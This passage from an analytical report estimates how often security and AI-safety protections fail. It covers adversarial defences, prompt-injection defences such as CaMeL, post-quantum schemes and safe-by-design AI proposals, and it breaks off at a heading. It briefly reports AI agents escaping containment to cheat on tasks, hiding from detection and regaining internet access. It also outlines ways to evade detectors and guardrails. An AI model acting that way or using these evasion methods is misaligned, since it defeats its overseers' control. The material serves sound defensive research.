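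The 48% figure is hard to update with research published since November 2023. Bernstein's later blog post *Understanding lattice risks* (cr.yp.to, 2026) describes two general improvements in 2025 to attacks on lattice designs, the family that includes Kyber, NIST's new encryption standard. It also describes a February 2026 paper that claims a small further reduction in the computation needed to attack Kyber itself, and three rounds of emergency repairs to Kyber's reference software. The post doesn't update the count for the 69 designs. Bernstein's rule excludes the software flaws, and each of the new attacks reduces the estimated security only slightly.

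### Which way the biases run

The known break rate is too low because nobody has examined some defences. Carlini et al. searched about 612,000 papers from ten years to collect test cases for AI agents, and found 1,652 that might propose a defence against adversarial examples. They narrowed these to 211 clearly different defences with public code, but could reproduce only 46 papers after spending a few hours on each. They also mention that later analysis had shown more than thirty published defences to be ineffective.

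Thirty is 14% of 211, although the two lists need not overlap. A defence can remain unbroken for years simply because its code is hard to run, so the other 86% do not necessarily work. More than three-quarters of the 211 would not run without further effort, so few people have probably tested them recently. The AI agents failed on all 16 implementations that used an old version of the TensorFlow software library, mostly because they kept calling functions that version doesn't have.

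The rate is also too low because some breaks are never published. According to Carlini et al., researchers usually don't consider breaking a single defence worth publishing, so they wait until they have found a flaw that affects many defences. Criminals and intelligence agencies also have reasons to keep successful attacks secret.

People who try and fail to break a defence rarely publish the result, so the share broken among defences *known to have been attacked* is probably too high. The ICLR study avoids this problem because it reports a result for every paper on its list.

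Counting partial breaks also raises the rate. Tramèr and colleagues accepted any clear drop in accuracy, but they left most of the thirteen defences no better than a baseline, so a stricter rule would lower their total only modestly. The effect is larger for Croce and Hein's models, where excluding small shortfalls lowers the rate from 98% to 27%.

Correlated failures don't push the rate in a predictable direction, but they make it less certain. All seven broken ICLR defences hid their gradients, so they are closer to one discovery repeated seven times than to seven independent ones. If any two outcomes in a set of n have correlation ρ, the set carries as much information as a smaller number of independent cases:

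effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nobody has measured ρ for these defences. If we assume a value of 0.25, the nine papers provide only as much information as three independent ones, and the interval widens from 45–94% to 27–97%. Another conference whose defences relied on a different idea could have had a very different rate.

Dividing the number of known breaks by the number of published protections therefore greatly understates the share of protections that would fail, while counting only the protections that attackers chose to target probably overstates it.

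### Estimated ranges

The ranges below are this report's own estimates and involve a good deal of judgement. Each is the chance that experts who know the design would fully or partly break the claim if they made a serious attempt.

| What supports the claim | Estimated chance of a break | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem that many experts have checked | Below 5% | No refutation of the core privacy and smoothing theorems |
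| A proof, but the claim is about working software | 30% to 80% | Audits of privacy software |
| Experiments only | 60% to 90% | ICLR 2018 and the other defence sets |
| An expectation based on structure, with neither proof nor thorough tests | 40% to 90% | Individual cases |

For experimental claims, the 78% from ICLR 2018 is the best starting point. The true figure could be higher, because attackers broke all of the detectors of 2017, the thirteen defences of 2020 and the language model defences, but those defences were selected too loosely to justify an estimate above 90%. The results for Croce and Hein's models lower the estimate only slightly, because the attacks were not tailored to each model. The chance of a full break is lower, perhaps 40% to 80%. A new variant of adversarial training with a modest claim would probably be less likely to break than either estimate implies.

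The estimate for theorems applies only to results that many people have studied and reused, which are famous partly because they survived. A new proof in a single paper deserves less confidence. For working software, the range is wide because the audits disagree. In 2022, Casacuberta and colleagues found that essentially all the differential privacy libraries they considered added too little noise to sums. The 2026 audit by Cebere and colleagues, however, found no violations in the tested parts of five libraries. Many of these failures were small, and developers could fix them without abandoning the method.

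Claims based on structure alone have the weakest evidence, since there is no cohort behind the estimate. Federated learning and PyTorch's restricted loader have both been broken, while safetensors has held for years. The low end of the estimated range is lower than for experimental claims because some structures, such as a file that contains no instructions, give an attacker very little to exploit. The high end is the same because nobody has seriously tried to break many of the others.

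## How long protections lasted

One measure of how long a protection lasted is the calendar time from the first public claim to the first public break. The other is the amount of work the break took once somebody seriously tried. Anthropic's improved classifiers lasted about a week in February 2025, but people spent about 3,700 hours attacking them in that time. The usual privacy values for shuffled training lasted nearly eight years, although Abadi and colleagues had disclosed in 2016 that their software did not match the proof's assumption.

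### Calendar time

The table shows how long protections took to break in the main cases, measured where possible from the first public version of the claim to the first public version of the attack. Ages of unbroken protections are as of December 2026.

| Protection | First claim | First break | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | January 2025 | February 2025 | About a week | Partial, then full after a year |
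| Harry Potter unlearning | October 2023 | October 2023 | Under a month | Partial |
| Backpropagation Clipping | February 2022 | February 2022 | Under a month | Partial |
| Seven ICLR 2018 defences | October 2017 | February 2018 | About 3 months | Six full, one partial |
| MetaSecAlign | July 2025 | October 2025 | 3 months | Full |
| InstaHide | July 2020 | November 2020 | 4 months | Full |
| TAR | August 2024 | December 2024 | 4 months | Partial |
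| RMU | March 2024 | August 2024 | 5 months | Partial |
| Defensive distillation | November 2015 | July 2016 | 8 months | Full |
| Glaze | February 2023 | October 2023 | 8 months | Partial, then full after 16 months |
| Antidistillation sampling | April 2025 | 2026 | 8 to 20 months | Partial |
| PyTorch restricted loading, version 2.6.0 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year | Partial |
| Green list with a secret key | January 2023 | February 2024 | 13 months | Partial |
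| Federated learning | April 2017 | June 2019 | 26 months | Partial |
| PyTorch restricted loading, original | October 2022 | April 2025 | 30 months | Full |
| SynthID for images | August 2023 | 2026 | About 3 years | Partial, in a small test |
| General-purpose privacy systems | 2009 | 2012 | About 3 years | Full |
| Smoothing certificates in ordinary arithmetic | February 2019 | July 2022 | 41 months | Partial |
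| Privacy values for shuffled training | July 2016 | March 2024 | Nearly 8 years | Partial |
| Filtered training data | August 2025 | None known | 16 months so far | Unbroken |
| Safetensors, since its audit | 2023 | None known | 3 years so far | Unbroken |
| SISA | December 2019 | None known | 7 years so far | Unbroken |
| Smoothing theorem | February 2019 | None known | Nearly 8 years so far | Unbroken |
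| Adversarial training | June 2017 | None known | 9 years so far | Unbroken |
| Core theorems of differential privacy | 2006 | None known | 20 years so far | Unbroken |

The broken protections lasted a median of eight months, counting the ICLR defences as one case. Three of the four that lasted longest came with proofs. Backpropagation Clipping also came with a proof but lasted less than a month.

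The eight-month median covers only protections that have been broken, and many of these cases are well known because somebody broke them, so a new protection won't necessarily last eight months. The dates also depend on when a capable attacker happened to look. Athalye and colleagues attacked the ICLR defences as a batch, so all seven failures have the same date, but the defences would presumably have failed just as badly a month earlier or a year later.

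### A survival estimate that counts the unbroken designs

Medical researchers have a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They keep these patients in the count as *censored* cases, meaning that the event had not happened by the last date on which anyone checked. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, divides time into periods and multiplies together the shares that survived each one:

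S = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here nᵢ is the number still unbroken at the start of period i, and dᵢ is the number broken during it.

The 69 post-quantum designs suit this method because NIST published them all at the same time and Bernstein recorded what happened to each. Cryptographers broke 21 designs in the first round, from December 2017 to January 2019. They broke 12 of the other 48 by November 2023, leaving 36:

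S = 48/69 × 36/48 = 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.52

Here the answer is simply 36/69, because Bernstein checked every design up to the same date. The method is more useful when protections appear at different times, as they do in machine learning, because it still counts a recent protection for the months when people could have attacked it.

About 6% of the remaining designs were broken each year in the second period, compared with about 28% in the first round. If the first-round rate had continued, only about 10 designs would have been unbroken in November 2023. The yearly survival rate is the share that survived t years, raised to the power 1/t. The second period lasted about 4.75 years, so its rate is 0.75^(1/4.75), or 0.94.

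The rate can fall like this even if no design gets stronger. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 100 designs each have a 50% chance of being broken in any year, and the other 50 each have a 2% chance. In the first year, 26 designs break. By the start of the fifth year, nearly all the weak designs have already been broken, and only about 5% of the remaining designs break that year.

The severity of the attacks fits this explanation. Attackers had carried out 14 of the 21 first-round attacks in practice, but only six of the 12 later ones. One first-round attack, on a design called Edon-K, recovered the secret in less than a minute. Cryptographers probably also paid less attention to the 20 designs that NIST dropped in 2019.

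Early failures were also common in the AES contest. Bernstein's *Cryptographic competitions* (2024) estimates a one-in-three chance that a cipher is broken in its first year, which is close to the 30% of post-quantum designs that broke in 13 months.

Under a more pessimistic model, every design can be broken, and designs differ only in how long it takes to find a break. Bernstein objects that the model is hard to test, because any break confirms it and any unbroken design can be said to need more time.

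Nobody has tracked a group of machine learning defences this systematically. The closest example is the group of nine defences in the ICLR 2018 papers. Seven were broken within about three months, and adversarial training was still unbroken nine years later.

### How much work a break takes

The best record of an expert at work is a video of every keystroke in an attack on "honeypots", a defence by Shan and colleagues. They trained a hidden weakness into an image classifier, expecting attackers who searched for weaknesses to find that one. A detector then compared the classifier's activations on each picture with a stored signature of the hidden weakness, and rejected the picture if the two were too similar.

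In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) took two and a half hours to get from first opening the code to the final break. A detector's score is the chance that it rates a random attacked picture as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. The inventors had reported at least 0.97 against existing attacks. Carlini first searched for changes that would both fool the classifier and lower the similarity the detector measures, which cut the score to 0.46. The inventors had tried the same kind of attack without success, and he could not explain why they failed.

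His second attack alternated between the classifier and the detector. While the classifier was still right, he tried at each step to fool it without making the picture look more suspicious to the detector. Once the classifier was wrong, he changed the picture only to make it look less suspicious. The score fell to 0.02, meaning the detector nearly always rated the attacked picture as the less suspicious of the two. An attacker who didn't know the signature could estimate it by averaging the activations of ordinary adversarial examples.

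Carlini wrote that this was typical and that the attacks on the thirteen defences of 2020 had taken about as long. He had years of practice, and the inventors had given him their code, so a newcomer would probably need much longer. The figure also excludes the time spent writing up the result.

The time an attack takes to run is a poor guide to how hard it was to find. Rainbow, a post-quantum signature design, went unbroken for about four years after NIST published it. The attack that broke it took an average of 53 hours on an ordinary laptop.

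### Automated attacks

AutoAdvExBench tests whether AI agents can do the kind of work Carlini recorded. Each agent receives a paper and its code, and must produce altered images that defeat the defence. In March 2025, Carlini et al. reported that the best agent broke 21% of 51 implementations of published defences. By July, the best single model had broken 30%, and a combination of agents tested by Carlini et al. had broken 37%. No later score seems to be public.

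In the March tests, giving an agent the published attack on a defence did not significantly help, which suggests that the agent struggled mainly to turn ideas into working code. A year later, agents could build effectively on earlier work. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly proposed and tested new attack algorithms for jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their algorithms beat more than 30 existing methods when the attacker had access to the model's weights. The agents did much worse without a library of earlier attacks.

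Automated attacks do not always succeed. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences against prompt injection, five of which had held up well against a fixed set of attacks on GPT-4o-mini, a small older model. Automatically generated attacks got past all five except Progent, a rule-based system. When *APEX* (2026) tried the same attack generator on agents running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the generator did little better than the original fixed attacks. The newer model may be harder to attack, or the generator may just be poorly suited to it.

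### HAWK

The clearest case of AI shortening the work comes from cryptography. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. Its designers presented it at a conference in December 2022 and entered it in a NIST competition. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in 60 hours.

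An attacker can recover a HAWK key by finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For HAWK-512, the designers had analysed attacks on a lattice of 1,024 dimensions. Claude found a symmetry that reduces the problem to finding shortest vectors in 257 dimensions. Mathematicians had proved in 2025 that such a symmetry would help an attacker, but they did not know of one in HAWK.

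*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that the attack reduces the number of operations needed to recover a HAWK-512 key from 2¹⁵⁰ to at most 2¹⁰⁸, or to about 2⁸¹ under less cautious assumptions. NIST estimated that breaking AES-128 takes about 2¹⁴³ operations, so HAWK-512 would count as broken under Bernstein's rule. Under the coding rule, this is a partial break after three years and seven months, because even 2⁸¹ operations would require an enormous amount of computing. The attack recovered keys for HAWK-256, a weakened version published as a challenge, within a few hours on one server.

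In those 60 hours, several agents worked in parallel, at a total cost of about $100,000. A researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography gave them occasional guidance. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack extends well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The 60-hour figure also describes one success, not the average over every scheme that a model has attacked. Still, such success was not limited to one company's model, since a separate preprint dated 17 July described a weaker attack on HAWK that GPT-5.6 had found with little human help.

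AI models have also found flaws in designs that people had stopped studying. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* describes how a Claude model found an error in the security proof of KINDI, which NIST had dropped in 2019, and then developed a working attack. KINDI had gone more than eight years without a known break, but this was apparently weak evidence that it was secure. It was one of the 36 post-quantum designs that Bernstein had counted as unbroken. If the attack counts as a break under his rule, the survival estimate falls to 35/69, or 51%.

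Claims of a break can also be wrong, and AI can help expose the mistake. In June 2026 four researchers published an attack that they conjectured would break HAWK in polynomial time, which would mean that longer keys added little protection. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes two days spent implementing the attack with AI models. A crucial step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a toy version of size 8, and in none of 51 trials at size 16. Saarinen traced the problem to a false assumption about how often that step would work.

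Checking an attack may now take longer than finding it. Claude found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES in a week, but two Anthropic researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because anyone could run it and see whether it recovered a key.

### Withdrawal, repair or silence

HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack, as NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* records. They could have tried to restore its strength by roughly doubling the key size, but its main attractions were small size and speed.

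Several teams tried to repair their defences after they were broken. Shan and colleagues added randomness and extra layers to the honeypots defence before the final version of their paper, but Carlini did not test the new version. A repair that nobody has attacked should not be trusted much just because its inventors responded to the first break. Sabre's inventors, for example, released three repaired versions in about a month, and Carlini broke them all.

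Some inventors never respond publicly after their defence is broken. There seems to be no systematic count of what happens to machine learning defences afterwards, so the best data come from an online game, Tensor Trust. Each player wrote instructions telling a language model to guard an imaginary bank account, and tried to break into other players' accounts with prompt injections. Players could read every attack on their own account, including successful ones.

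Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, studied 563,349 records of attacks in a game from June 2023 to February 2024. In only 27% of 12,531 break-ins, the account's owner returned to the game within a week. Owners put a changed defence into use within the week in 78% of those cases, so only 21% of all the break-ins led to a changed defence that quickly.

The repairs helped but often left the weakness in place. Close variants of a successful attack worked against the same player 52% of the time before a change and 22% afterwards. The success rate for exact copies fell from 86% to 36%. The before and after figures cover different sets of break-ins. In the 203 cases that allowed a stricter comparison, the success rate fell by 24.5 percentage points more against the same player than against other players.

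Seeing an attack also taught players how to use it. Within a week, they targeted other players with 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks that were circulating but had not reached them. Chen and colleagues suggest that security tools might describe an attack's technique to its target without showing the full text. The game used models that are now old. Nobody lost real money, so companies may well repair their systems more carefully than these players did.

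Whether repeated repair can ever be enough depends on how many attacks there are. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, consider a system with N possible attacks. They assume that testers have at least a probability ε of finding each unrepaired attack in every round, that every repair works, and that later updates never undo it. The chance that any attack remains after t rounds is then at most

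N(1 − ε)^t

With 1,000 possible attacks and ε = 0.05, 231 rounds are enough to make this chance less than 1%. Tensor Trust is far from meeting these assumptions, because more than a third of exact copies of attacks still worked after a repair. Longer conversations and new tools also keep adding possible attacks on language models. Majumdar and Chavan show that defenders may then eventually repair each attack yet never reach a time when none is left.

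## What the record implies for AI designs said to be safe by construction

Several research groups have proposed AI designs that they expect to be safe because of how the system works. Most of these alignment-by-architecture designs are too new, or too far from a working product, for anyone to have tried hard to break them. The record of older protections can partly make up for this lack of testing, if the new designs resemble those protections in the ways that matter.

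### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, described a family of designs with three parts:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* uses the world model to check the AI against the specification, and produces a proof or a limit on the probability of a violation.

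The AI can affect the world only in ways the verifier has approved, so nobody needs to understand its inner workings. For a self-driving car, the specification might limit the chance of a collision, and the world model would cover other drivers, pedestrians and the weather.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and count only the top three levels as strong guarantees. A proven upper limit on the chance of failure is at level 9. Automated attacks on the system, however sophisticated, rank below the top three levels.

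Even a flawless proof applies only to the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps. A plan that the verifier has proved safe will then be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, the guarantee is 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. A 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps needs an ε of about 0.00001. These percentages are minimums, since an error in the model does not always cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that all three parts are hard to build, and that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware.

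The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this approach since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. In November 2025 it ended its search for a team to develop specialised AI models. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Nora Ammann writes in the programme's May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that £18 million has moved to tools for modelling and proof. The programme had also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifier, but she now considers timely international agreement less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and one candidate is a formally verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems.

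### The dispute over formal guarantees

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objected that formal proofs of AI safety would cover only simplified models of the world. He gave the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers could guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but not that it would land safely.

Ammann replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (early 2025) that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and that may be all a safety proof needs. Specialists call such a model a *sound overapproximation*, because it allows for everything that can happen and perhaps for some things that can't.

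It is hard to make the model's predictions narrow enough to be useful. A prediction that the temperature will stay below a million degrees is sound, but too broad to help run a power station. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic who had attended the workshop behind the original paper called the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible" and the whole approach "vaporware". Another commenter asked how anyone could build such a model of human psychology, which a safety proof would need if the AI might manipulate people.

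Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the AI's plan to be safe under all of them. This works if people's possible reactions are limited, as they are when a pedestrian meets a slow-moving car. A set that covered everything someone might do after talking to a very persuasive AI would probably rule out almost every plan.

The workshop critic also complained that supporters use closed, well-understood settings to argue that guarantees are feasible, but general AI to argue that they are necessary. Their plans for DNA synthesis illustrate the difference. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the original paper, described a gatekeeper that lets a synthesis machine make only sequences that a biosafety board has already approved. Checking a sequence against a list is easy, although protecting the machine from physical tampering is not. The original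 paper also proposed an AI that would work out whether a given sequence could be harmful, which requires a reliable model of how molecules cause disease. Success with the list would be little evidence that such an AI is possible.

Omohundro argued that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI systems will find and exploit its weaknesses. If he is right, guarantees are necessary, but they could still be impossible to obtain.

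Ammann's best argument is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and in a formal model they are at least written down. Other people can then check them, as they did with differential privacy. But in her 2026 plan, she writes that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust "concentrates" in the specifications and the assumptions around them. Several protections with proofs have failed because an assumption was false, so having AI do more of the proving will not remove that risk.

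### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a powerful AI that is not an agent. Their Scientist AI would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. One component would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They call the design "trustworthy and safe by design".

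Several features are meant to stop the AI from developing goals. The training objective does not depend on the real-world effects of the AI's predictions. Users can also ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist. An ordinary election forecast might sway voters and help bring about the result it predicts, but a forecast for a world without the AI leaves out that effect.

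One use would be as a guardrail for AI agents. If an agent proposed installing a software update, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if

P(harm | action) > τ

where τ is the highest risk that people are willing to accept.

Bengio and colleagues also claimed, in a 2025 paper that made the case without equations, that more computing power would make the system safer, because its training problem has a single best solution and more computing should bring the system closer to it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio et al., 2026) then presented a formal argument that the constraints that make the predictor accurate also penalize coordinated deception. Its guarantees cover misalignment and agency that arise inside the predictor, but they do not prevent anyone from using it as part of an agent.

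Bengio gives another reason for confidence in a recorded talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. He argues that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors, so one is unlikely to emerge by accident. But adversarial examples are rare too, and a directed search still finds them. Training is also a search, and it could find a rare kind of predictor if that kind scored better. The argument therefore depends on showing that goals give a predictor no advantage in training.

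LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the design, has a commitment of up to $300 million from Canada and Germany. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the new paper as a formal safety case. LawZero promises more on its website, describing a system without hidden goals, "eliminating the risks caused by misalignment". Google's announcement of federated learning was also broader than the paper behind it. *AI Safety* (2026) more modestly treats Scientist AI as one component of a system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

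### CaMeL

CaMeL makes a narrower claim and already exists as working software. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in 2025, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, to protect agents that read untrusted text. It divides the work as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, and nothing else, and writes a complete plan in the form of a short program.
2. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan.
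3. When a step involves untrusted text, a second model reads the text and returns a value, such as a date or a price. It can't add or change steps.
4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks it against security rules before acting.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a plumber's invoice and pay it. The plan might be to search the inbox, read the amount and account number from the invoice, and make the payment. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's emails, the agent does not forward them, because the plan has no such step and the planning model never receives the invoice. Security researchers call this protection *control flow integrity*.

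A forged invoice could still supply the wrong account number. Only the security rules can stop this kind of attack on the *data flow*, for instance by allowing payments only to accounts the user has paid before. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) rates CaMeL as fully enforcing both kinds of protection, but notes that CaMeL's guarantees do not cover the model's judgement. If a user asks which of two plumbers is better, a fake review can still produce a bad recommendation.

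These protections make an agent less useful. In the test described earlier, CaMeL completed almost as many tasks as an undefended agent, but Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on CaMeL's security rules halves its usefulness on a set of banking tasks. An operator who switches the rules off to get more work done keeps the control flow protection but loses much of the protection against forged invoices.

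Garby and colleagues also argue that systems like CaMeL are hard to trust fully, because mistakes are easy to make when tracking where data came from. They built an alternative in which the program that calls the language model comes with machine-checked security theorems. With its protection always on, it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with the rules off. Attacks succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs that were attacked, which suggests that the theorems do not cover everything the benchmark counts as a successful attack.

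Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because the planning model can't see the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner write out in advance what to do in each situation that might arise. The plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL's plans on simpler office tasks. The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected one.

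They report that the design retains up to 57% of the performance of a leading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The protected agent reached that figure with five attempts at each of 109 tasks, which, judging by the totals, are the ones unprotected Claude had solved. The protected agent solved only 28% of them on its first attempt.

Foerster and colleagues also found a weakness they call *branch steering*. An attacker can mislead the model that reads the screen, so that the agent follows an unsuitable branch of its own plan. Their attacks got past both extra checks they tried. This is an out-of-scope break, because the design guarantees only that the agent stays within its plan. They also left out CaMeL's security rules, which are hard to apply to mouse clicks because the same click can log in or delete a file.

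In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, Shkolnikov (2026) separates what he has proved from what he has measured. In his design, a fixed program uses only trusted inputs to decide which operation to run and whether to permit any outside action. He proves that untrusted text cannot change those decisions if the program works correctly and labels every input with its true source. Untrusted text can still affect the wording of an answer, and his defence against that stopped 94% of attacks in a held-out test and 87% under adaptive attack.

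### Choosing a reference class

A *reference class* is the group of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. The choice of class can determine the conclusion here, because the estimated chance of a break ranges from below 5% for a well-studied theorem to between 60% and 90% for a claim supported only by experiments.

| Design | Support for the claim so far | Closest older cases |
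|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed Safe AI for general use | An expectation based on structure | Federated learning in 2017 |
| Guaranteed Safe AI for a firewall | A proof about software, once someone completes it | Privacy software with proofs |
| Scientist AI | A formal argument about the predictor | Privacy proofs that described training inaccurately |
| CaMeL | Structure, plus mostly static tests | Safetensors and PyTorch's restricted loader |
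| The system of Garby and colleagues | Machine-checked theorems about running code | Privacy software with proofs |

The five designs work in different ways, so a single class, such as machine learning defences, would not fit them all. CaMeL and the system of Garby and colleagues control actions with ordinary code, so the history of security software is more relevant to them than the history of image classifiers. Scientist AI's predictor would be a trained network, so the machine learning record applies to it more directly.

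The class should also match the claim people rely on. The low failure rate of famous theorems applies to statements such as "no untrusted input can change the plan", but not to "this agent is safe", even if someone cites a proof of the first to support the second.

### Carlini's warning

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini warned alignment researchers that they could repeat his field's failure. Researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples and made little progress, even though their objective was clear and anyone could test a defence by following the gradient. A classifier only had to give each altered picture its original label. Carlini said he could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, but that probably nobody could do this for a language model.

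Alignment researchers have no formal definition of harmful text, and automated searches for attacks are harder to build for text than for images. Such a search needs a score that rises gradually as an attack gets closer to success, and it has to change whole words rather than make tiny changes in colour. Carlini granted that text might be easier to defend because it offers an attacker fewer choices than an image does, but he worried that researchers would not know whether they had succeeded. He advised choosing problems that can be solved without also solving adversarial examples.

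CaMeL largely follows this advice, since it can block an unplanned action without recognising the attack behind it. A Scientist AI guardrail does not, because it has to estimate the risk of any action an agent might propose. Guaranteed Safe AI is meant to supply the clear objective Carlini said was missing, though someone still has to write a correct specification of harm.

Carlini thinks some approaches have done less badly than others. In his 2022 slides, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, he complained that undergraduates were still breaking newly published defences. But the result that surprised him most was the progress on certified robustness for ImageNet, which rests on proofs. His warning therefore applies most strongly to designs that depend on a trained model responding well to every possible input.

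### Whether the comparison is fair

Image defences failed because people attacked them, but an AI used by a cooperative company might have no attacker. Carlini answers that an attacker reveals the worst case, so if someone trying to cause a failure can't, chance won't either. But an attacker's success shows only that a failure is possible, not that it will happen by accident.

However, a capable AI may search for weaknesses itself. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face found a way out of containment without any human attacker. In a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio cites recent cases in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection.

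An agent can defeat a guardrail without bad intentions if it keeps changing a rejected plan until something passes. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000 and the agent tries 3,000 harmful variations, the chance that at least one gets through is 95%, assuming the errors are independent. Scientist AI might have no goals of its own and still face this kind of pressure from the agents it supervises.

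Good average behaviour may be enough when individual failures are minor. Nobody demands proof that a translation program will never make a mistake. For serious accidents, establishing an average takes a great deal of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a car that drives a million miles without needing intervention probably fails less than once per million miles. But a car that failed exactly that often would have a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher takes about three million miles without a failure. The result also holds only while conditions stay the same, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that other drivers might become more aggressive around such cars. The estimate would be even less reliable for an AI that behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested.

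Developers can also repair a design, as they did with shuffled training batches and PyTorch's loader, so not every break should be treated as fatal. But a repair requires someone to notice the failure in time to act, and Bengio and colleagues worry about a loss of human control that might be irreversible. Less dramatic failures can also be permanent, since nobody can recall leaked emails or published model weights. Even a prompt repair may not hold. After OpenAI rebuilt its package server, agents reached the internet again.

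Ammann describes one approach in which an advanced controller runs the system and a simpler one stands by to take over. The verifier only has to show that the simpler controller could still return the system to a safe state if it took over within the next few steps. This could work well for a drone that can land or a factory that can shut down. It would help much less with an AI that had already copied itself to other computers, because there would be no safe state to return to.

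Protections backed by proofs have held up much better than those backed only by experiments. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. But engineers had many collapsed bridges to learn from, and they didn't face an adversary looking for weaknesses in their calculations. The proofs that have held up in machine learning also concern limited, exactly defined properties. This record is encouraging for a verified firewall or for CaMeL's control over plans, but only mildly so for a guarantee that depends on a model of human society.

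### An illustrative update

Bayes' rule shows how much a period of testing should change an estimate. A claim here is "breakable" if experts could fully or partly break it, and otherwise "sound". In terms of odds,

odds after testing = odds before × P(survives | breakable) / P(survives | sound)

Seven of the nine ICLR 2018 defences broke, which gives starting odds of 7 to 2 that a new design is breakable. Suppose the design then survives a year of well-funded adaptive testing. Assume that a breakable design would survive such a year one time in four, and that a sound design would always survive. The new odds are

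7/2 × 1/4 = 0.875 to 1

which is a probability of 0.875 / 1.875, or 47%. A year of serious testing has lowered the chance that the design is breakable from 78% to slightly less than half.

Both inputs are illustrative, and changing them makes a large difference:

| Chance that it is breakable before testing | A breakable design survives 1 time in 2 | 1 time in 4 | 1 time in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
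| 90% | 82% | 69% | 47% |
| 78% (ICLR 2018) | 64% | 47% | 26% |
| 48% (post-quantum designs) | 31% | 19% | 8% |
| 5% (upper estimate for a well-studied theorem) | 2.6% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

The assumed survival rate of one in four may be too low. Of the 33 post-quantum designs with breaks known by 2023, 12 had survived the first 13 months. At least 36% of the breakable designs therefore lasted that long, even in a famous public competition. Using 36% instead of 25% raises the answer from 47% to 56%.

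Testing alone would have to be extremely thorough to justify great confidence in a design. Lowering the probability that a design can be broken from 78% to 5% requires a test that a breakable design would pass only about one time in 67. A design needs far less testing if it starts with better odds because it has a sound proof or gives an attacker little to exploit.

A second year of testing usually adds less information than the first, because a breakable design that has survived one year is probably one of the harder ones to break. If the second year were as informative as the first, it would lower the 47% estimate to 18%. If breakable designs that survived the first year also survive the second three times in four, the estimate falls only to 40%. A new method of attack can make later testing more informative again, as Claude's attack on HAWK did after two years of expert review.

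A 47% chance that a claim is breakable doesn't imply a 47% chance of disaster, because the break might be partial, require an attack that takes substantial resources, or affect something unimportant. A design with a 5% chance of being breakable could still be too dangerous to use if one failure would be permanent.

### What should raise or lower trust

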